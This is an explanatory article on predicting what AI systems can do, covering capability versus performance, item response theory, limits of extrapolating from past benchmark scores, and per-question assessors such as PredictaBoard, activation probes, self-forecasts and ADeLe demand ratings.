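# Assessing What AI Systems Can Do with Tests, Trends and Learned Predictors

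## Capability, performance and prediction

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do. Most of it today concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge collections of writing to predict the next piece of text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The usual evaluation tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A developer runs the model on the tasks and publishes the percentage it got right.

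That percentage describes past performance, but almost everyone who uses it wants to predict something else. A hospital wants to know how the model will do on its own patients' records, and a regulator may want to know how next year's model will do. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is a core part of evaluation, and compares benchmarks to university entrance tests, which admissions offices use because they expect the marks to predict how well students will do in their degrees. Evaluators can predict from a system's behaviour on tests, from trends in scores over time, and from statistical models trained on earlier results. All of this evidence comes from systems that have already been measured, so evaluators need to know when a predictor fitted to past behaviour remains valid for a system that is stronger, built differently, or behaves differently under test.

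### What a system scored and what it can do

Performance is what a system scored on a given test, with a given prompt, tools and budget. Capability is what it would reliably succeed at if it tried, under stated conditions. The "if it tried" condition comes from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. They adapt an old analysis of human ability, according to which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try.

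Because "trying" is an odd word for a program, Harding and Sharadin replace it with a check on outputs. An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task explains the output better than any rival explanation does. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". But if the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, it will keep answering 57 when the numbers change, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add. The evaluator discards such outputs, counts successes among the rest, and repeats this under several sets of conditions. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability.

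A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. Earlier language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Language models do not receive text as letters. Software called a tokeniser first splits it into chunks, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens the failure to a limit of perception, since the model has no direct access to the letters it is supposed to count. An evaluator could test this explanation by typing the word with spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly across many words, it can count letters under those conditions, and the original failure came from how the text was split. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat the tokeniser as part of the test conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting vases.

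The account makes inability hard to prove, because some untried prompt might have worked. Harding and Sharadin concede that if the evaluator has to throw out most of the outputs, the few that remain support only a weak claim about reliability. They also concede that no behavioural check can separate two capabilities that yield the same outputs in every condition. An evaluator can, however, state the conditions under which a system was tested. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, say a report should specify the exact version of the system, its settings, its tools, the prompting method and the limit on computation. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools, sampling or extra training that bring out a model's best performance, and the strength of a capability claim depends on how well the evaluator has done this.

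### Tests, trajectories and learned predictors

In a behavioural test, evaluators give a system a set of tasks and score its outputs. The great advantage of this method is that they observe the system itself. They can change one condition and watch what happens, which sometimes reveals differences that a score conceals. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a case from robotics research in which a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks. Such a controller could do damage on physical hardware, but the difference was visible only in its actions, not in its score. However, a test covers only the tasks somebody put in it, and nobody can run it on a model that does not exist yet.

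A trajectory is a sequence of scores over time. It shows the direction and rate of change, which a single test cannot. Some trajectories come from one training run, in which the developer saves copies of a model as it learns and tests each copy. The architecture and training plan usually stay fixed, so the curve follows one system as it develops. Other trajectories run across successive models, such as the best score each year. Each point is then a different product with its own size, data and training methods, and the line through the points mixes the effects of these differences. Neither kind of trajectory shows why scores changed or whether the cause will persist.

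A learned predictor is a statistical or neural model fitted to past evaluation results to predict results not yet observed. It might use a model's scores on nine benchmarks to predict its score on a tenth. Researchers call a predictor an assessor if it works at the level of single questions, estimating the probability that a given system succeeds on a given item. Unlike a trend line drawn by eye, a predictor gives an explicit number for a specific case, which anyone can later check against the actual result. It can also combine far more results than a person could weigh. But it is limited by its data, since everything it learns comes from the systems and tasks that other people chose for evaluation.

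### The logistic success curve

Many of these predictors build on one formula, borrowed from the theory of school and aptitude tests. It gives the probability P that a test-taker solves an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Ability describes the test-taker, difficulty describes the item, and both are measured on the same scale. If a = 1, ability is 2 and difficulty is 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 73%. With the same a, P is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 27% when difficulty exceeds ability by one unit. The graph of P against ability is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

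The factor a, called discrimination, sets the steepness. With a = 2, the 73% becomes 88% and the 27% becomes 12%, so the item separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones more sharply. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the simpler versions of the formula and one that adds a floor for guessing. On a question with four options and a floor of 25%, the model in the example would have a success probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%.

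Evaluators have a table of right and wrong answers, with models as rows and items as columns. They cannot observe abilities or difficulties directly, so item response theory estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that would make those answers most probable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) puts the number of parameters to estimate at N + 2M for N models and M items, one per model and two per item. Once the item parameters have been fitted, a new model can be tested on only some of the items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates the ability of a previously untested model from its answers and the fitted item parameters. Putting that ability back into the formula gives the probability that the model would correctly answer each item it has not attempted.

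Ability in item response theory differs from the percentage correct. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that an ordinary average treats all questions as equally informative. Under item response theory, however, two models with the same percentage can receive different abilities if their errors fall on questions with different discriminations.

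The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so an ability of 2 has meaning only relative to the models and items used in the fit. The formula also assumes that, once ability is fixed, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Ten questions about the same obscure statute would break that assumption, because a model trained on the statute will tend to get all ten right. A single ability number also can't distinguish models that are equally strong overall but strong in different areas. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) addresses this by adding a two-dimensional map of models and items. The closer a model is to an item on the map, the higher its predicted chance of success.

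### A predictor that fits the past and misses the next model

The same reasoning applies to whole benchmarks. A score matrix is a table with models as rows, benchmarks or items as columns, and scores in the cells. In the invented matrix below, a predictor estimates each model's programming score from its mathematics score.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Predicted programming | Size of error |
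|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 29 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 39 | 40 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| E (new) | 85 | 58 | 75 | 17 |

Models A to D are the source models, whose known results were used to fit the predictor. Model E is the target model, whose programming score is to be predicted. The straight line that best fits the four source models puts the programming score 10 points below the mathematics score. Its mean absolute error, the average size of its errors regardless of direction, is one point.

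The one-point error is optimistic because the line was fitted to the same scores it is tested on. A fairer check is to hide one model, refit the line to the other three and predict the hidden model's score. The error is 1.4 points when B or C is hidden. Both have mathematics scores between those of the remaining models, so predicting their scores is interpolation, or prediction inside the range of the source models. When D, the strongest of the four, is hidden, the error grows to 3.3 points. This is extrapolation, or prediction for a target outside that range. For E, which scores 25 points above D in mathematics, the prediction is wrong by 17 points. A model built on a new architecture may also lie outside the range, even if its scores are middling.

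Good predictions also include a measure of uncertainty, and calibration is how well that uncertainty matches what happens. If a well-calibrated assessor gives each of a thousand items a 70% chance of success, the model should succeed on about 700 of them. If a well-calibrated forecaster issues 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the true score. Calibration alone is not enough, because an assessor that gave every item the model's average success rate would be well calibrated but could not distinguish hard items from easy ones. Calibration also holds only for the kind of case on which it was checked. For example, an interval of four points either side of the prediction would have contained the scores of models A to D, even in the hide-one check, but E's score is 13 points below the interval's lower end.

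### The premises behind a prediction

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, propose a useful method for investigating why E might have missed. A benchmark score supports a larger conclusion only when combined with other assumptions, so the evaluator should write those assumptions down and look for evidence on each. They compare the steps of the inference to the spans of a bridge, where the whole can fail if one span does, even if the others stand. A prediction about a new system from old scores depends on three such assumptions.

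**Past scores reflect ability.** Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language model benchmarks, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Suppose the mathematics questions had leaked into E's training data. Its 85 would then reflect memory, its real mathematical ability might be nearer 68, and subtracting 10 would have given the right answer. More questions of the same sort would not help. Jo and Wilson argue that the errors of AI systems are often systematic, shifting with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, whereas test theory treats errors as random noise that averages out.

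**The relation between scores is stable.** This relation might change at higher scores, even if E earned its 85 without any leak or trick. Suppose 40% of the programming tasks are long projects that A to D never completed. All their points came from the short tasks, where progress was steady, and E has now completed nearly all of those. The line would then give wrong predictions for any model that got this far.

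Models' rankings can carry over to a new test even when their scores do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers later rebuilt with new pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. Similarly, in the invented matrix, someone who predicted only that E would beat D at programming would have been right.

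**The new system belongs to the population the relation was learned from.** Burden illustrates the danger of applying a test outside that population with a dog that sits a human intelligence test. The dog scores nothing, at least partly because it cannot read, and the test's good record with people does not carry over to dogs. Similarly, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fitted abilities do not automatically mean the same thing for different groups of test-takers.

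With AI systems, the boundary of the population is easy to miss. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that, in results from a public leaderboard, a standard statistical method for extracting abilities from scores produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. If performance in mathematics and programming rose together from A to D only because each model was bigger than the last, then a developer who instead gives E months of extra training on mathematics problems has made a different kind of model. The old relation may still hold for the old kind but be of little use for predicting E's performance.

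All three explanations are consistent with the 17-point miss, so the miss alone cannot show which premise was false. Testing with new mathematics questions would reveal a leak, and breaking down the programming score by task length would reveal the bend. To check the third premise, the evaluator needs to know how E was built, which a table of scores does not show.

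## Assessors that predict success on a single question

The invented matrix of models A to E gave each model one score per benchmark, which is too coarse for many decisions. A company that uses a language model to process invoices wants to know which ones the model will get wrong, and an average score of 70% doesn't help. An assessor would estimate the probability that the model will get each invoice right. The researchers who introduced assessors in 2022 proposed that every deployed AI system should have its own.

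*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) writes an assessor as R(r | π, μ), the probability of a result r given a description π of the system and a description μ of the item. When answers are marked right or wrong, r is 1 or 0, and the evaluator wants the probability that r = 1.

### From marked answers to a probability

To build an assessor, the evaluator first collects records of past tests, each consisting of a system, an item and a mark. The evaluator then turns the items into numbers. These can be hand-made features, such as question length, or ratings of the abilities an item demands, as in the ADeLe method. Many assessors use a text embedding, which is a list of numbers (often thousands) that a separate neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

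The evaluator then fits a classifier to the records. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses. Fitting finds weights that make the recorded marks probable. For a new question, the evaluator computes the embedding, and the classifier returns the probability that the system will answer correctly, without running the system. Item response theory alone can't do this for a question nobody has tried, because there are no answers from which to estimate its difficulty.

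The main practical use of an assessor is what Zhou and colleagues call an anticipative reject option. If the predicted probability of success is too low, the user sends the question to a person or a better model without running the first model. An ordinary reject option runs the model first and discards the answer if the model's confidence in it is low.

### Rejecting spreadsheet entries before the model runs

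Zhou and colleagues tried this on data wrangling, which here means putting messy spreadsheet entries into one format. Each prompt contained up to ten worked examples, such as a date and the same date rewritten, followed by an entry to convert. Their data were graded answers from four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and from 22 Google models. They described every piece of text in the prompt with 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it starts with a digit, and added facts about the model, such as its size. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

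They used AUROC to measure how well the assessor separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On GPT-3's answers, the assessor reached 0.916. GPT-3's own confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer it produced, reached 0.929, but it is available only after the model has run.

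The team then rejected every item to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed about 5,340 items, roughly 22% of the GPT-3 test items, and saved a similar share of the computation. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, 46% of all its failures. It had answered the other 226 correctly, fewer than 2% of its correct answers. Running the assessor takes almost no computation, since each prediction requires about 1,450 comparisons between numbers.

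However, 226 out of 5,340 is 4.2%, and a well-calibrated assessor would have been below 1% on these items. The ranking was good enough to save money even though the probabilities were too low. The test was also easy, because the entries were new but the models were the same ones that had supplied the training records. The 54 features would be of little use for a legal question.

### Describing a new model by its answers to 100 items

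A new model has no past results for an assessor to learn from. An evaluator could run it on thousands of items and fit a specific assessor, meaning one for that model alone, but would have to do so again for each release. Facts such as size and architecture could help, but developers of commercial models often keep them secret. To reduce the testing needed, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, described each model by its results on a small, fixed set of reference items.

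With 100 reference items, a model becomes a list of 100 ones and zeros. The evaluator joins this list to the features of some other item and trains one classifier, the generic assessor, on the results of all the earlier models. A new model then only has to answer the 100 reference items. The item features that worked best most often were similarities between the embedding of the item in question and the embeddings of the reference items. The prediction can then depend on how the model did on the reference items that most resemble the new one. (Other researchers use small sets of items to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark, which is a different aim.)

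Pacchiardi and colleagues used 4,285 items from HELM-Lite, a public set of benchmarks, with results for 30 models. They also assembled a collection called KindsOfReasoning, which has 37,529 items from 22 existing datasets, and ran 14 OpenAI models on it. They deliberately chose target models that were unlike the source models. On KindsOfReasoning, the source models were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the targets were four versions of the stronger GPT-4. On HELM-Lite, the targets came from Anthropic and Meta, and none of the source models did.

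When the test items came from the same mix of datasets as the training items, the generic assessor ranked them only slightly less well than the specific assessors did. On KindsOfReasoning, each specific assessor had used more than 26,000 results from its target model, although a check with 3,000 gave nearly the same performance. Using more than 100 reference items helped little, and choosing them at random worked about as well as several elaborate selection methods.

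The researchers also held out whole kinds of task, such as training on everything except arithmetic and then testing on arithmetic. The rankings generally got worse, and on some of these splits even the specific assessors performed poorly. On four of the seven splits, the generic assessor did worse than a simpler method that left out either the earlier models or the new model's own answers.

Changing the model therefore reduced the assessors' performance less in these experiments than changing the task did. This is encouraging for predicting stronger systems, but the experiments measured performance with AUROC, which depends only on how the assessor ranks the items. An assessor fitted to weak models could rank GPT-4's items well while greatly underestimating its chance of success on all of them, just as the straight line in the invented matrix got model E's rank right and its score wrong.

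### Scoring the model and the assessor together

Assessors are hard to compare across models because a model that almost always fails is easy to predict. A common measure of prediction error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better. An assessor can get a perfect score of 0 on a model that always fails by predicting failure every time. In the data-wrangling study, the smallest Google model converted fewer than 2% of the entries correctly, and the assessor's Brier score for it was 0.005. For the largest GPT-3, which got 69% right, the score was 0.125. A ranking by prediction error would therefore put the Google model first, even though it was far less accurate.

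*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictability, therefore scores each model and its assessor as a pair. The invented example below ranks ten items by predicted success. For each item, the last column gives the model's accuracy if the user accepts that item and every item above it.

| Item | Predicted success | Result | Accuracy on accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
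| 1 | 95% | right | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | right | 100% |
| 3 | 85% | right | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | right | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | wrong | 80% |
| 6 | 60% | right | 83% |
| 7 | 50% | wrong | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | right | 75% |
| 9 | 20% | wrong | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | wrong | 60% |

With no rejection, the model gets six of the ten items right. If the user rejects everything below 60%, six items remain and the model gets five of them right, an error rate of 17%. The four rejected items are three failures and one success, item 8. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the accepted items against the share of items rejected.

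The predictably valid region is the largest share of items the user can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. If the limit is 20%, the region here is 60% of the items, because accepting item 7 or anything below it raises the error rate above the limit. If the limit is 10%, the region is the first four items, or 40%. A model that always fails has a region of zero at either limit, however well its assessor predicts the failures.

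The PredictaBoard team paired each of 41 models with 12 assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. The assessors used only the text of the question. The team fitted them on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and tested them on the rest. Most pairs did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7.

The best pairs had a large valid region at an error limit of 20%, but the strongest model needed little filtering to meet that limit because it already answered 75% of the questions correctly. The region shrank drastically at limits of 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for every pair at stricter limits. It was also smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, where the best pairs were different from those on MMLU-Pro. The most accurate model in the study was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024,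 so results may differ for current models.

These AUROCs are far below the 0.916 of the data-wrangling study. One likely reason is that the data-wrangling prompts contained from zero to ten worked examples, and GPT-3's accuracy rose steeply with that number. An assessor could rank those items fairly well just by counting the examples, a shortcut that isn't available for multiple-choice questions.

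### Reading the model's activations

PredictaBoard forbids assessors from using the model's answers but lets them use its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes the question. A probe is a small classifier fitted to these numbers. The model has to process the question, which takes some computation, but it doesn't have to generate an answer.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a simple probe. They ran a model on thousands of trivia questions and recorded its activations at the end of each question. They then averaged the activations for the questions it went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The result is a direction in activation space, and the further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

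The team compared the probe with a text-embedding assessor trained on the same trivia, and with asking the model for its confidence. They tested these methods on six open models, first on trivia and then, without retraining, on other kinds of question. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Questions | Text assessor | Activation probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
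| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| School maths word problems | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The text assessor did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but it lost much of its predictive power on other tasks and did worse than guessing on arithmetic. The probe kept most of its predictive power on cities, birth years and simple sums. Pacchiardi and colleagues had suggested that text assessors do poorly on new tasks because the embeddings lack the relevant information or because the models' failures are partly random. The first explanation must be at least partly right for questions about cities, because the probe could predict failures that the text assessor missed.

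No method worked on the word problems, which come from the GSM8K benchmark and take several steps of reasoning. Activations can still carry information about success in mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics problems and mostly reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85, generally higher than those from word frequencies or question length. A probe trained on trivia seems to pick out a direction in the activations that matters for recalling facts, while success in multi-step reasoning appears to lie along a different one. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on code.

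They also found that a probe can predict less well when the model reasons for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, has settings for how long it reasons before answering. Going from the low to the high setting raised its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The drop is probably related to the probe using the model's state before the reasoning begins, since with longer reasoning more of what decides the answer happens afterwards. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, but it did much worse than the simple one on a different set of competition problems, where the task was to predict how often the model would succeed. If longer reasoning has the same effect in other models, probes will be weakest on the systems that reason longest.

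Even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted separate probes for two smaller models and for GPT-OSS-20B at each of three reasoning settings, then sent each problem to whichever of these five options had the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. The probes were trained on similar problems, so the saving may not carry over to users whose questions differ.

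### Asking the model for its own forecast

A user can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. This requires no training data or access to activations, and it works for any task that can be put into words. Stated confidence was usually the weakest signal in the table above, but on simple arithmetic, for example, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.91, higher than its probe.

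Language models tend to overestimate their own chances of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most could rank tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except within Anthropic's Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

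Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their chance of success before they began tasks in a computer's command line, such as configuring a server. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On one task from the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

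Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the forecasts, because the size of the error varies with the task's difficulty. All three models' forecasts were lower on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell by more. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency across a range of tests, with the greatest overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. A correction based on easy tasks could therefore make forecasts for hard tasks worse.

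Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested self-prediction on problems with no known answer. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50% every time.

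The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. Because these numbers are small and some of the solved problems shared a method of proof, the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The model had also chosen the problems itself, so the result may not hold for problems that someone else picked. But a mathematician with time for only a few attempts would have done better to start at the top of the model's list, without treating its percentages as real chances of success.

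## ADeLe's predictions from task demands

Assessors that read only the text of questions can fail when the kind of task changes, as the one trained on trivia did on arithmetic. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for features that keep their meaning from one task to the next. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates how much each question demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science, and uses the ratings to predict an AI system's success. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* under the same title.

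### Eighteen scales of demand

Each scale has a rubric, a written guide to rating a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, quantitative reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences.

The remaining two measure what makes a question harder without requiring more ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete the task. A question with ten easy sums gives more chances for a mistake than a question with one, though the arithmetic is no harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or websites, from which a model might have memorised it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, so it is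 75% for a question with four options.

One question can score high on one scale and zero on another. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues tied each level to the share of people who could answer a question at that level, so that a 4 on one scale would be comparable to a 4 on another. Roughly one person in ten should be able to solve a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. They got this rule from education statistics, which bear most directly on the knowledge scales, and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb. They leave proper calibration to future work, so nobody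 has yet shown that the same share of people can solve a level-4 logic question as a level-4 chemistry question.

### Labels from GPT-4o, checked against people

The team's collection has 16,108 questions, so rating each on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgments. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, or about 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole collection on all 18. The team therefore used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each judgment, GPT-4o receives the question and one rubric, which includes three example questions per level. It is instructed to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5.

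To check the labels, the team drew 50 questions for each scale, and three people rated each question independently. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. The team measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they are as spread out as random ones. A value above 0.7 conventionally counts as good. Agreement among the three people averaged 0.83 before any discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86, and the lowest value was 0.75, for applied science.

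However, the raters were five of the paper's authors, so these figures do not show that people outside the team would read the rubrics the same way. Agreement also cannot establish that the ratings capture what makes a question hard for an AI system, which depends on whether the ratings predict the system's success.

### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team plots its success rate at each level of demand. A model might fail a chemistry question because its logical reasoning is weak, so they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. For natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. They then fit an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science,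 so it should answer more than half of level-3 questions correctly and fewer than half of level-5 ones.

The curve resembles the one in item response theory, where adding new models to the fit can change every estimate of difficulty and ability. In ADeLe, however, the rubric fixes the difficulty in advance, and a model's ability depends only on its own results.

Ability also depends less than accuracy does on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural science questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

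Ability estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. Few questions reach level 5, and the strongest models still solve a good share of them, so some curves do not fall to 50% within the range of the data. To constrain the curves, the team adds an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and gives it half the total weight in the fit. Any ability estimate above 5 is therefore an extrapolation that depends partly on this choice.

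### From a question to a predicted success rate

Suppose Maya buys five boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 17 pencils. How many does she have left? This invented question resembles those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Zhou and colleagues rate a typical GSM8K problem at level 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for learning and abstraction, and give it low ratings for the other demands. These ratings make up the problem's demand profile.

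The model's abilities on the same scales form its ability profile. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to reason before answering, has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 on those three scales. All three are far above what the pencil question demands, so the model should get it right.

The logistic formula can turn this comparison into a probability. Suppose that only quantitative reasoning matters and that the steepness a is 3, a value chosen for illustration. With an ability of 4.5 and a demand of 2, the chance of success is 99.9%. It would still be 95% with an ability of 3, but only 5% with an ability of 1. Zhou and colleagues make the same argument without assuming a steepness. They say that cutting the model's quantitative ability to 3 would make little difference on GSM8K, but cutting it to 1 would make a large difference.

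For their main predictions, the team fitted a random forest to each model's results. Each decision tree in the forest uses a question's 19 numbers to group it with others, by conditions such as whether the quantitative demand is above 3, and estimates the chance of success from how the model did on the questions in the same group. The pencil question would be grouped with other easy sums and get a high probability. A question from OlymMATH Hard, a set of competition problems with demands of 4 and 5 on some scales, would get a much lower one. The model's actual accuracy was 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard.

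### Results on new questions, tasks and benchmarks

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1. The team compared the demand-based assessor with two that used the question text instead. One was a random forest that used GloVe embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model trained further to predict success. Once the labels existed, fitting the demand-based assessor took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while training the Llama assessor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

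The team held out single questions, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates across ten bands of predictions. All figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

| Held out | Measure | Demand ratings | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
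|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions | Calibration error | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Tasks | Calibration error | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Benchmarks | Calibration error | 3.7 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked successes above failures as well as the demand ratings did, but its probabilities were less accurate. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings did better on both measures, and the GloVe assessor ranked questions slightly worse than chance.

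These averages combine results that differ by kind of model. On new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor had an AUROC of 0.826 when predicting GPT-4o's results, while the fine-tuned Llama assessor had 0.740. For o1, the most accurate model in the study and one that reasons at length before answering, the advantage in ranking almost disappeared, with AUROCs of 0.710 and 0.704. The demand-based assessor was still better calibrated for o1, with an error of 1.5 points against 9.5.

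Zhou and colleagues blame the weaker results on a lack of suitable questions. The 20 benchmarks do not cover every combination of demands, and few of their questions are difficult for the best models. They expect that better coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for new questions, but the experiments did not test this.

The questions were also tidier than what users type. The team started with 21,996 questions and dropped more than a quarter. It dropped most of these because GPT-4o judged the question ambiguous or subjective or the answer key wrong, or because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Predictions may be worse for unfiltered questions.

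A larger limit is that these are all specific assessors, each fitted to thousands of results from the model it predicts. Holding out a benchmark therefore tests them on unfamiliar questions but not on an unfamiliar model.

The research reports an AUROC of 0.88, a measure of ranking, for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks. Some accounts overstate the results. *ADeLe*, a summary on Microsoft's website, gives the matching figure as about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o.

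### Benchmarks that measure something else

The demand ratings can also be used to evaluate benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a test of logical reasoning should contain questions at many levels of logical demand and involve little else. They required an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at least 1 on the scales a benchmark is meant to measure, and an average below 2 on all the others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements.

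The Civil Service Examination benchmark is described as a test of logical reasoning. By these criteria, its questions varied enough in the applied and social science knowledge they require, but not in the logic. MedCalcBench, described as a test of medical calculation, varied most clearly in how much text the model has to search through. In a later defence of the method, the ADeLe Team lists 14 benchmarks by the overlap between the abilities they are said to measure and those they do measure. SciBench had the most overlap, at 40%, and nine benchmarks had none.

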